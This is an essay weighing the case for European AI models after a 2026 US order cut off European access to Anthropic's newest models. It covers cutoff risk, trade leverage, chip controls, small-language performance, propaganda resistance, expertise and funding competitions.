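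The Commission's first aim was more modest, to regain access to the American models. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi (2026), *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Virkkunen called Europe an economic opportunity rather than a security risk, though she said the episode underlined the need for technological sovereignty (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). At the G7 summit on 17 June, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told Anthropic's chief executive and other leaders that both sides had an interest in using the best models safely (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). Officials in Brussels also held talks with the White House about restoring access (The Next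 Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)).

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that the order wasn't aimed at Europe. Export controls depend on whether the recipient is foreign, so any order under them has to concern foreigners. Other American laws offered no quick way to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The main emergency-powers law requires the president to declare a national emergency with a substantially foreign source, and the Defense Production Act is designed to direct production rather than recall products. According to press reports, officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone. That would have taken the models away from Americans too, which is an unlikely first step for a government trying to coerce Europe.

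This seems right about the motive. Christakis also points out that the EU has long wanted governments to be able to restrict dangerous models. If a European company had built Fable 5, a European regulator might have faced the same warning and the same pressure to act. Europe would have made the decision itself, but the model might still have gone offline.

Equal treatment ended on 26 June, when approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back while European ones were still waiting. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the model only in September, more than three months after Anthropic had agreed in principle to give it access. Techzine reports that the agency still didn't get the newest version, 5.1. It isn't clear how much of the delay was due to the US government and how much to Anthropic. ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September, according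 to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, so American policy can't have been to keep the agency away from every strong model.

A future order could cut off Europeans while leaving most Americans with access. Anthropic shut down worldwide because it couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice. Sorting them by country is much easier, and AI companies already refuse service in some countries, so an order to stop serving customers in the EU would be simple to carry out.

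Companies can withhold models without being ordered to. When Anthropic first announced a Mythos model in April 2026, it chose 12 American technology companies as its main partners and gave access to about 40 other organisations. The Decoder reports that, of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico contacted, only Germany's confirmed being in talks with Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model. Meta also chose to exclude EU users from Llama 4's licence. The EU has some influence over such decisions, because companies want to sell there. Regnier said the Commission would use its new enforcement powers under the AI Act, if needed, to get access to Mythos from August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). ENISA got access the following month, though the two may be unrelated.

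### What Europe would lose

The June suspension probably did Europe very little harm. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few organisations had built anything important on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned mainly about systems set up to adopt the newest model automatically, and their owners could switch them back to Opus 4.8.

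A European model would hardly have reduced even this small loss. Someone who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both almost certainly better than any European model available in June. The main exception is computer security. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding flaws before attackers do, and European banks and hospitals had no real substitute for it. A European model could have replaced it only by matching the best models in the world.

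A wider cut would be very different:

| What Europe loses | What remains | What a European model adds |
|---|---|---|
| One new model, as in June | Older and rival American models | Almost nothing, unless it is about as good |
| All closed American models | European models and downloaded weights | A lot for some users, if there are enough chips to run it |
| American cloud services as well | European-owned data centres | Little at first, because many users would have nowhere to run it |

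If all the closed American models became unavailable at once, millions of users would turn to Mistral in the same week. Europe has too little AI compute for Mistral and its partners to serve everyone, so governments would presumably have to decide which users to serve first. Spare computing capacity and a plan for sharing it out might therefore prevent as much of the loss as a better model would.

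Restrictions could also mean that Europeans routinely get new models later than Americans. A European model would then help only if the delay were longer than the European developer's own lag. If that lag is 6 to 12 months, as CFG estimated before Large 4 came out, a two-week wait like the one for GPT-5.6 would give nobody a reason to switch, but a two-year wait would make European models the best available to many users.

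### The value of a domestic model as insurance

A domestic model can be treated as insurance against losing access to foreign ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a cutoff that would cost Europe €40 billion, roughly 0.2% of the EU's annual output. The expected loss is €2 billion a year, so a domestic model that averted half of it would be worth €1 billion a year.

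But Europeans could also download foreign open-weight models and run them on their own machines. If those would already avert 40% of the loss, the domestic model adds only the remaining ten percentage points:

0.05 × €40 billion × (0.5 − 0.4) = €0.2 billion a year

| Change to the example | Yearly value the domestic model adds |
|---|---|
| None | €0.2 billion |
| The yearly chance of a cut is 1% | €0.04 billion |
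| A cut costs €200 billion | €1 billion |
| The domestic model averts 60% of the loss | €0.4 billion |
| Foreign weights avert only 20% | €0.6 billion |
| Foreign weights avert 50% | Nothing |

Raising the domestic model's share from 50% to 60% doubles the gap between it and the foreign weights. This doubles the domestic model's value, just as doubling the chance of a cut would. People who argue about sovereignty tend to concentrate on how likely a cut is, but they could agree on that and still differ by a factor of five about what a European model is worth, because they assume different gaps.

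The example also assumes that the domestic model and the foreign weights help largely the same users, but they might not. A defence ministry may refuse to use Chinese weights because of the risk of backdoors, and nobody can be sure that foreign developers will keep publishing good weights. If the domestic model averted half of the loss that remained after using foreign weights, it would add €0.6 billion a year instead of €0.2 billion. However, a European cloud company can host a foreign open-weight model for customers who lack the skill to run it, which increases the overlap in users.

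Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Chinese open-weight models may prove irresistible because they are cheap to run and perform comparably to American models. If the revised Artificial Analysis index is right, this overstates their performance. But an emergency substitute doesn't have to match the original, and the gap may not matter for summarising letters or answering routine questions.

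European organisations already have some protection against a cutoff, because they can keep copies of Large 4. Assessments of new public funding should count only what it adds, such as a better successor or one that wouldn't otherwise exist. The protection also has to be renewed, because a model that averts half the loss from a cutoff this year will avert less in two years, when users have grown used to better models.

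#### How likely is a cut?

The June suspension is weak evidence about the 5% yearly chance of a long, general cut. If a full year without American models would cost €40 billion, each day would cost about €110 million. Another 19-day suspension like June's would then cost around €0.2 billion if older models covered nine-tenths of the loss. Even if that happened every year, it would do only a tenth as much damage as the €2 billion a year expected from a long, general cut. The value of the insurance depends on the chance of such a cut, which has never happened.

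The lack of a general cutoff so far is weak evidence that one is unlikely. General-purpose chatbots have been widely used for only about four years, and even if the chance of a general cutoff were 15% a year, there would be a slightly better than even chance of seeing none in that time.

Tech Policy Press' *Washington Could Activate a Kill Switch to Terminate European Access* considers a deliberate cut unlikely, because trade and investment between the United States and the EU came to €1.6 trillion in 2023 and even hinting at a cut would drive customers away. Reiners also thinks the fears are overblown, since the White House could put pressure on its allies in ways that would harm the United States less than shutting down its most profitable companies. Administration officials also seem to understand the commercial risk. In 2025 they relaxed controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, arguing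 that a strict ban would only send customers to Huawei.

These arguments depend on the American government making careful decisions, and the June order doesn't look like one. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from a Berlin think tank, calls the administration's use of export controls on chips and models "somewhat erratic". Reiners himself calls the order a knee-jerk response. He also writes that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit. That claim is hard to reconcile with the lifting of the controls two weeks later.

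Security scares may well become more common as models become more capable. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that some restrictions would have come sooner or later. But a security scare is most likely to affect the newest model, and users can fall back on the previous one. A general loss of access would more probably come from a serious political break between the United States and Europe. That looks unlikely in any given year, though an estimate of 5% a year doesn't seem absurd.

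### Threats in trade talks

A government that can cut off Europe's access to AI models can benefit from that power by threatening to use it, even if it never does. The insurance calculation counts only actual cutoffs, so it omits any concessions Europe might make to prevent one.

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) gives an example from banking. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a small Swiss bank, which would have cut it off from dollars. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure, so the proposal alone had been enough, although MBaer was already in serious trouble in Switzerland.

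In a better-known case, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Khan then reportedly lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected this after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service altogether. Unlike the June order, these measures had named targets, so they better illustrate how cutting off access could be used as a threat.

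*The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces European fears to the US administration's suspension of intelligence-sharing and weapons deliveries to Ukraine and its attacks on European technology rules. It describes a growing concern that trade tensions could lead the United States to use Europe's technological dependence against it.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that the US government threatens the €40 billion cut during a trade dispute, and European negotiators think there is a 20% chance that it would follow through. They should be willing to give up at most €8 billion to prevent it. If foreign weights would avert 40% of the loss, that limit falls to €4.8 billion. If a domestic model raised the averted share to 50%, the limit would fall to €4 billion. With one such threat every five years, the domestic model would be worth up to another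 €0.16 billion a year, nearly doubling the earlier €0.2 billion.

A good substitute might also discourage threats to cut off access, which would be worth even more. This is probably the best reason to think the simple calculation undervalues European models. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* similarly describes the EU's policy as an attempt to create spare capacity and bargaining power in some parts of the supply chain rather than independence in all of them.

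One reason to be cautious about this argument is that Europe can make threats of its own, above all over ASML's chipmaking machines. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June, after France had received informal assurances that members wouldn't have to copy American export controls on products such as ASML's. Europe had enough bargaining power to protect its exports this way, but not to secure its supplies. Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, also asked for a guarantee of access to American chips and models and didn't get one.

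The other reason is that sovereignty policies can cause trade disputes. Steptoe, as the title of its analysis suggests, expects the EU's planned rules to complicate negotiations with the United States. Training a model probably won't cause much offence, but rules that steer public contracts away from American companies are more likely to. A government that needs such rules to find customers for its model should count possible retaliation as one of the project's drawbacks.

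### European models on American chips

A European model trained on Nvidia chips, such as Large 4, protects Europe against losing access to American models but leaves it exposed to controls on chips. Chavez applies this objection to CADA in general, arguing that a cloud service still depends on American chips, software and updates after its ownership changes.

American governments have long used export controls on chips, and these have a much firmer legal basis than the June letter. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that extended these controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the framework also covered some weights produced outside the United States, if the developer had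 used advanced chips made with American technology. In principle, a French company could have needed American permission to send its own model from one country to another.

The rule had large exceptions, including one for companies based in certain allied countries, and it didn't apply to open-weight models such as Large 4. Large 4 probably also falls below the threshold. At an assumed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for each chip, its 5.5 million chip-hours come to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, but the rule shows that the United States can claim authority over a European model because of the chips used to train it. It also set much stricter limits on chip sales to Poland, Greece and 15 other EU member states than on sales to France or Germany.

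Governments can also use chips for bargaining. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department was considering a rule that would require foreign buyers of large numbers of AI chips to invest in American AI infrastructure, according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, which appears to be a reposted article. Such a rule would affect buyers the size of the planned AI Gigafactories most.

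Still, a cut in chip deliveries would take effect far more slowly than a cut in access to a model. Anthropic's users lost Fable 5 within hours, whereas Mistral could keep serving its existing models for years on the chips it already has. A European model trained on American chips therefore gives Europe time to negotiate or find other suppliers. The amount of time depends on how many chips are already installed in Europe and who owns them.

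## The economic, language and expertise arguments for European models

Even if the United States never cut off access again, European governments would have other reasons to want models of their own. One is that many people expect the owners of AI models to collect most of the profits. Supporters of European models also say that foreign models serve small languages and European values badly, and that engineers who stop building models soon lose the skill. These arguments support building quite different models, and some may not require a new one.

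### Profits from making models

The economic argument is that AI will create enormous gains, that the companies owning the models will keep a large share, and that the profits, taxes and skilled jobs will go wherever those companies are. On this view, Europe should own some of those companies.

Stasenko and Langlais, who run the small European laboratory Pleias, published *EU AI* (2026) two days after the June suspension. They say that roughly three quarters of European AI investment goes into applications built on foreign models. They point out that an application company only rents the model its product runs on, so it depends on the owner's decisions.

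The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, doubt that even an owner with that much power can charge a lot. Customers can switch models by changing little more than their settings, and they keep their own data. Open-weight models also limit what anyone can charge. MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese one, costs $1.15 per million tokens of output, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the profits to go to chip suppliers, which have few rivals, and to companies that reorganise their work around AI. A tax authority, for example, can already use AI to spot suspicious returns, but even with a better model, officials would still have to justify each decision and let the taxpayer appeal.

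But customers would not pay 22 times as much for Claude if they could swap one model for another. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also report that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the first quarter's, and an operating profit of about $559 million. That much revenue suggests that the product is not interchangeable, although the profit is only about 5% of it.

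*Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, which Grimm wrote with a colleague, takes nearly the opposite view. Where law firms, traders or job applicants compete, a slightly better model can decide who wins, so customers pay heavily for the best one. Its developer can spend that revenue on staying ahead. The paper concludes that "the second mover earns nothing", and notes that the revenue Mistral reported earlier in 2026 was less than 1% of Anthropic's.

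Neither view supports the economic case for a European model. If Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right, Europe has little profit to capture, while Grimm's view implies that the profit is large but a latecomer won't get it. The economic case holds only if models differ enough for their owners to charge a premium, but not so much that only the best one sells.

Customers who care about origin might provide such a market. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) examined 22 decisions by European public bodies between 2005 and 2025 to move away from dominant software. Before 2020 these bodies mostly wanted to save money or avoid being locked in to one vendor. Since then they have mostly cited sovereignty, and some have also wanted to invest in local industry. In over 700 comments on the technology forum Hacker News, Sarkar also found people willing to accept a weaker product because it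 was European. Forum comments are weak evidence of what people would pay. And if Europeans pay extra for a European model, much of its profit is a transfer from other Europeans, not a gain for Europe.

### Gains from using them

The gains from using AI look much larger than the profits from making it. IPE's *Macro brief*, an investor's summary, cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in Germany and France. These estimates cover the whole economy, regardless of who owns the models.

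If Europeans account for a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, in line with Europe's share of world output, a rough estimate is that they would pay the company $11 billion a year at the second-quarter rate. About $0.6 billion of that would be profit. Europe would also lose the wages and taxes, but much of the rest pays for computing, and a European developer would have to import most of its chips too. By comparison, raising the EU's productivity growth by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about €20 billion in the first year. Anthropic is only one company and its revenue is growing very fast, so the comparison could soon look different.

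A policy brief from SUERF (2026), a European network of financial economists, draws on European Investment Bank research to argue that Europe is well placed to make these gains. It finds that productivity gains from AI and big data are greater in high-tech manufacturing, where the EU is strong, and that EU firms can obtain them without leading AI research. *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reaches a similar conclusion by argument rather than measurement. It says a lead in model development doesn't last, because competitors can train on the leader's outputs, as DeepSeek reportedly did with OpenAI's.

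Part of the case for concentrating on use has become weaker. CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, reports a view among analysts that advances in frontier models are becoming more incremental. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that experts see faster progress. They say that AI could barely handle simple tasks about three years ago and now nearly exceeds what researchers' tests can measure. They also call models behind the frontier an "imperfect substitute" for the best ones. But this makes access to the best models more valuable, whoever owns them, and Europeans can usually buy that access.

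Software development may be the best reason to worry about who owns AI models. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that as AI agents plan, write and test more software, whoever controls the models and the knowledge around them gains control over how software is made. A carmaker that rents AI agents would then depend on their supplier for part of its production process. Changing models is easy today, but it could become harder as companies build up specifications, tests and work records tailored to one supplier's agents. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that coding might be an exception to their argument, because model developers could use their customers' work to improve the models.

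Garicano and Saa-Requejo still propose that a coalition of middle-sized powers pay for a public, open-weight model a step or two behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive and provide an alternative if access becomes restricted. Users would benefit from lower prices, while the model's owners would make little or no profit. But as long as Chinese open-weight models hold prices down, a European one would add competition mainly for customers who won't use Chinese models.

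### Which models work in small languages

The language argument starts from the fact that most text on the web is in English and developers have little commercial reason to make a model good at Maltese. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, say that existing models represent the first languages of nearly 170 million Europeans only partially or poorly. They cite a finding that models such as Llama 3, released in 2024, made a linguistic error in about one word in six when writing freely.

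*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from a much newer test. Nine models played 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the EU. In one game, a model describes a word without using certain related words, and another copy of the same model tries to guess it. A program checks whether the players follow the rules and reach the goal. The score multiplies the share of games a model finishes by its average quality in those games, so finishing 80% of games with an average quality of 70 gives 56.

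| Model | English | Estonian | Latvian | Maltese | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (US, closed) | 91.8 | 92.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (US, closed) | 84.4 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.2 (China, open-weight) | 65.6 | 65.5 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China, open-weight) | 64.8 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 64.3 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B (China, open-weight) | 55.6 | 46.8 | 50.2 | 40.1 | 32.4 |
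| Mistral Large 3 (France, open-weight) | 54.6 | 31.5 | 32.7 | 12.3 | 19.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (Switzerland, open-source) | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Both closed American models beat every open-weight model in all 24 official languages. GPT-5.4 does as well in Estonian, Latvian and Maltese as in English. Mistral Large 3 scores lower overall and drops much further outside English, to 58% of its English score in Estonian and 23% in Maltese. China's GLM-5.2 does no worse in Estonian than in English and keeps 69% of its English score in Maltese.

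In 2026 the gap in ability has almost closed for the best American models. It remains wide for open-weight models, and among those in the table it is widest for the two European ones. A government that chose Mistral Large 3 over GPT-5.4 to support its small language would have made the service worse.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to European models. Hakimov and colleagues ran the test before the release of Large 4, which Mistral trained on all the official languages. They tested only the small version of Apertus and left out EuroLLM, which was built specifically for EU languages. They also ran each language only once, and native speakers checked the games in just six languages, none of which are among the four small ones in the table. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gap between 92 and 12 in Maltese is far too large for these problems to explain.

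Hakimov and colleagues found that the open-weight models did better in languages with more text on the public web (a correlation of 0.72), while the closed models showed almost no such relationship. They conclude that equal quality is achievable, but not from public web text alone, and suggest using public broadcasters' archives. They also argue that market incentives won't be enough for the smallest languages. Their results make that less certain, since models from two companies with no obvious commercial interest in Maltese already handle it well. General ability may carry over to small languages once a model is good enough, but the companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell.

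#### The price of a word

The remaining disadvantage for users of closed models is largely cost. Providers charge by the token, and Hakimov and colleagues found that most models split an English word into about 1.4 tokens on average and a Maltese word into about 3. Finnish, Estonian, Latvian and Greek need nearly as many. Across all the models, the median language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. In Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much to run as in English and got only 58% of its English score.

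A developer can avoid most of this by choosing a different vocabulary at the start. Tilde, the small Latvian company behind TildeOpen, adjusted the model's vocabulary until the same text took a similar number of tokens in each of 17 languages, including Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian. Teams that adapt someone else's model can also change the vocabulary, as the Greek and Polish projects did, but doing so takes extra training.

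#### Fluency and knowledge

A model can complete a task in Estonian while writing clumsy Estonian, and Hakimov and colleagues' games don't measure style. Tilde concentrated on the quality of the writing. According to Bergmanis and colleagues, the company repeated scarce texts up to about two and a half times during training. It gave the languages equal shares at the beginning and end, and gave larger languages more in between. Human reviewers found up to ten times fewer linguistic errors per 100 words in its model's text than in that of Google's Gemma 2, a model of similar size.

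TildeOpen also scored 99.0% on a grammar test, against 95.7% for Gemma 2. But Gemma 2 scored higher on national exams in their original languages, with 71.2% against 66.6%, and led by almost ten points on a broad knowledge test. Gemma 2 is from 2024, so a current model of the same size would probably do better on all of these tests.

The pattern is similar for EuroLLM, which has EU research funding. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports scores averaged over the EU's 24 official languages. The model scores 83.9 on one translation test, level with Google's Gemma 3 27B (84.0) and ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B (81.8). On a hard knowledge test it scores only 46.8, compared with 61.6 for Gemma and 71.3 for Qwen. A translation office could reasonably choose EuroLLM, but someone who wants medical or legal answers in Slovak should probably use another model.

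Knowledge of a country's culture is a separate skill, and tests often measure it badly. EuroEval, a widely used leaderboard, covers 18 European languages. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that its Icelandic tests include machine-translated American tests and a set of questions that Google's Gemini generated from Wikipedia. A model could do well on the translated tests without knowing much about Iceland. The Institute of the Estonian Language's leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, seems better, with separate tests of idioms, terminology and local trivia. Its overall score is less useful because it averages whichever tests a model has taken, and these may differ between models. Where good cultural tests exist, a model's size seems to matter more than where it was made. On the Polish test, Gemini beat the Polish model Bielik by 24 points.

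### Whether European models have European values

Some supporters want European models because a foreign developer's politics might influence its models' answers. There is good evidence of this for Chinese models. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's model "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" when discussing Estonian security. Work for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found that content controls in Chinese models extend well beyond China's domestic politics.

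A European model doesn't necessarily give better answers. The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 themes of Russian propaganda, such as the status of Crimea and the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. The institute asked the questions in English, Estonian and Russian, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Some questions were neutral, some contained false assumptions, and some were meant to draw out misinformation.

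The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models came top, led by Fable 5 with 95.2, and that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus was close behind the leaders. Mistral's models were in the bottom third. Trabucchi's *European AI and the propaganda test* ranks Mistral 47th out of 60, and Desmarais (2026) reports that the institute judged all four Mistral models it tested likely to use Russian propaganda.

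An Anthropic model graded the answers, so Anthropic's first place calls for some caution, although specialists in disinformation checked the grading. Any bias towards Anthropic wouldn't explain why Mistral did worse than Qwen. In a separate audit for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, Blachez (2026) tested Mistral's chatbot with false claims about the war in Iran that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-aligned sources had spread. The chatbot repeated them 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French. According to the news aggregator ThreatCluster, Mistral responded to the Estonian results by saying that the institute had used unoptimised models and by pointing to its own filters. That may be true, but many public bodies would presumably download the same unoptimised models.

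Qwen's results show why "European values" are hard to measure with a single score. It resists Russian propaganda well, but it belongs to a family of models with Chinese content controls. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* scores models against the AI Act and European human-rights law. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 67, but an Estonian ministry would be unwise to prefer DeepSeek on that basis.

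Bruegel argues that the law a developer has to follow matters more than where the developer is based. European companies can also build in biases or act against European standards, so Bruegel says the EU should enforce the AI Act evenly and not favour local firms. Enforcement works for things the law can define, such as discrimination in hiring, but less well for history questions, because no regulator will write down the right answers about Crimea and thousands of other subjects.

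Developers have to make choices about such subjects, and Tilde made them deliberately. Bergmanis and colleagues excluded websites on official propaganda blacklists. They then sorted the remaining Russian text by topic and removed groups of documents with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian total. This crude method must also have removed honest Russian writing on those subjects. But Tilde could decide what to exclude, whereas a customer of OpenAI can't. A public body that only wants better answers about Crimea could adapt an existing model instead and test it in Estonian and Russian.

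### A skill that needs practice

Stasenko and Langlais's most forceful argument is about expertise. Developers used to train a model as a one-off project, but now they use existing models to select the training text, create practice tasks and check the results for the next model. Stasenko and Langlais write that this know-how "decays the moment you stop doing it" and that no amount of computing power can restore it. They count about ten competitive laboratories each in the United States and China, and one or none in Europe.

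They run a laboratory that would benefit if governments agreed, and they wrote before Mistral released Large 4. They also offer little direct evidence that engineers forget. But methods have changed so much since 2023 that a team which stopped then would be badly out of date even if it remembered everything.

Small European teams have learned a good deal by training models. Tilde trained TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights, on 768 AMD chips in LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. Training took about 1.5 million chip-hours. The error rate kept jumping, so the engineers had to make smaller adjustments to the weights. Problems like this may not appear until a run is large, which makes them hard to learn about from papers.

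The EuroLLM team improved quickly with practice. For the latest version, it kept a similar base model but changed the later training. Its 22-billion-parameter model rose from 39.3 to 46.8 on the hard knowledge test, while its translation performance stayed the same. Part of that gain came from other developers' models. *EuroLLM-22B* explains that the team used answers written by DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models, among others. Stasenko and Langlais criticise this kind of dependence, particularly on Chinese models, at the stage where developers now create new abilities.

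Both teams also used somewhat older methods. TildeOpen follows the design of Llama 3 and, like EuroLLM, uses all its weights for every token. The EuroLLM team removed the worked reasoning from its training examples and trained the model on finished answers, without the reinforcement learning that now produces many of the gains. Mistral's Large 4, by contrast, uses only a small part of its weights for each token and had weeks of reinforcement learning. If the purpose of public money is to preserve expertise, it should go to teams that use current methods, even on small models, because building another model like those of 2024 would preserve much less.

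#### Practising behind the frontier

Even with the right practice, Europe may not reach the frontier. An opinion article published by VUB, a university in Brussels, calls it "simply impossible" to build a model that competes at the top, mainly because the best models now help to improve themselves. Grimm points to Meta, which has offered researchers over $100 million each and is spending more on chips than Germany spends on defence, but still hasn't caught up.

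Meta's trouble supports the part of the expertise argument that says money can't buy the know-how. But Meta has also been training models continuously for years, so practice isn't enough either. A European laboratory that keeps training models behind the frontier may stay behind it.

Expertise has more modest uses even if Europe doesn't catch up. Engineers who have trained a model are better at judging and adapting other people's, and they could build on a good existing open model if new ones stopped being released. The Centre for Future Generations points out that open weights come without the deployment systems, safety tools and compliance work that closed providers include. An organisation that wants to build these itself needs machine-learning engineers, whom Europe already struggles to retain.

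#### Engineers who leave

The experts consulted by the European Commission say the EU trains a significant share of the world's AI talent, but most frontier work takes place elsewhere. They list difficulty attracting and keeping staff among the barriers to building frontier AI in Europe, though they consider computing power and energy more urgent.

Europe can lose much of the expertise it builds through training when engineers leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that European projects teach 40 engineers a year to train large models and that 20% of those with the skill leave Europe each year. Their number settles at 200, where departures equal the 40 newly trained. If 40% leave each year, it settles at 100, and the projects would have to train 80 a year to get back to 200. A grant that pays for only one model could easily increase departures, because the team has to look for work just as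 it has learned the job.

Europe doesn't always lose when its researchers work for foreign companies. Former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral, Europe's most successful laboratory, in 2023, using skills that American companies had paid for. A policy that made it harder for those companies to employ researchers in Europe could therefore do damage. Publishing code and data, as the EuroLLM team does, also helps, because some of the knowledge stays when people leave.

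### Different aims need different models

| Aim | Model that would serve it | What might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, cheaper service in small languages | Small or medium-sized open-weight model with a balanced vocabulary | Adapting an existing model |
| Lower prices and a choice of supplier | Open-weight model a step or two behind the frontier | Foreign open-weight models, while developers keep releasing them |
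| Profits from the most capable AI | Frontier model | Gains from faster adoption |
| Answers that reflect European norms | No particular size | Filtering, adaptation and local tests |
| Skilled engineers | A series of models built with current methods | Research jobs at foreign companies in Europe |

A model of TildeOpen's size can run inside a Latvian hospital and write good Latvian, but it won't compete with Claude at writing software. A frontier model might write both Latvian and software well, but it would be too large for the hospital's own server, and using it in Latvian would probably still cost more than using it in English unless its developer chose the vocabulary to avoid this.

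Governments should therefore be wary of using the language argument to justify a frontier model. The best American models already handle small languages well enough that a European one isn't needed for that purpose, and a much smaller model can provide local control and lower costs. The economic argument does require a model at or near the frontier, where a European project is least likely to succeed. The expertise argument is the most flexible of the three about model size, since engineers can practise current methods on a model small enough for several teams to train one every year.

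## Public money for training European models

Most universities and small companies cannot afford to train even the small models that several teams produce every year, so European developers other than Mistral depend heavily on public support. Much of this support is free supercomputer time, and the rest comes from research grants, prizes and national programmes. Funders set conditions on who may apply, how large the model must be, which languages it must cover and how much the developers must publish. These conditions largely determine whether anyone outside the project can use the model.

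EuroHPC provides much of the free computing. It has bought 12 supercomputers and is adding 13 smaller "antennas" to its AI Factories (EuroHPC JU, 2026). But developers who win computing time must still pay engineers who know how to use it.

Grants can pay for engineers, but they are often divided into small amounts. The European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond* describes calls worth €297 million that opened on 17 November 2026 under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Four AI topics share €107 million of this. They include frontier AI with safety by design, but also robotics, faster adoption of AI in industry, and European AI for poorer countries. Applications close in March 2027, so the winners will probably start work about a year after the calls opened, which is a long time in AI.

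Germany's innovation agency is taking a bigger risk. SPRIND (2026) is offering €125 million over 24 months and takes no shares in return. Ten teams start with up to €3 million each, those that reach the next stage get up to €8 million more, and finalists get up to another €15.5 million, for a possible total of €26.5 million per team. SPRIND wants new designs and training methods and excludes incremental improvements. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* quotes the agency's warning that "without training its own models, Europe risks deepening its strategic dependence". Yet the rules exclude a team that competently copies the best Chinese methods, even though it would probably have a usable model sooner.

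The British government requires frontier AI projects in the Innovation Funding Service's *Funding competition AI Champions* to deliver at least one item from a list that includes a proof of concept and a plan for obtaining computing power. Each project must also report its results against success criteria set in advance and state the remaining technical risks.

Much larger sums may come through IPCEI-AI, a scheme for "important projects of common European interest", which governments may subsidise beyond the EU's usual limits on state aid. *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 member states plan to put over €10 billion into industrial AI this way. That covers far more than models, so the total is a poor measure of planned spending on training.

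### The two Grand Challenges

The EU has also run two competitions with supercomputer time as the main prize. The Large AI Grand Challenge took applications from November 2023 to January 2024. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge opened on 13 February 2026 and closed two months later. The rules changed a lot between the two, as the European Commission's *The Large AI Grand Challenge is ongoing* and Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) show.

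| | Large AI Grand Challenge | Frontier AI Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Single small or medium-sized companies established in the EU | Companies established in the EU and under EU control, with academic partners if they wish |
| Experience | Large-scale AI models | Models with over 100 billion weights |
| Minimum size | 30 billion weights | 400 billion weights |
| Languages | No general rule | All 24 official EU languages |
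| Training from scratch | Compulsory | Not among the announced conditions |
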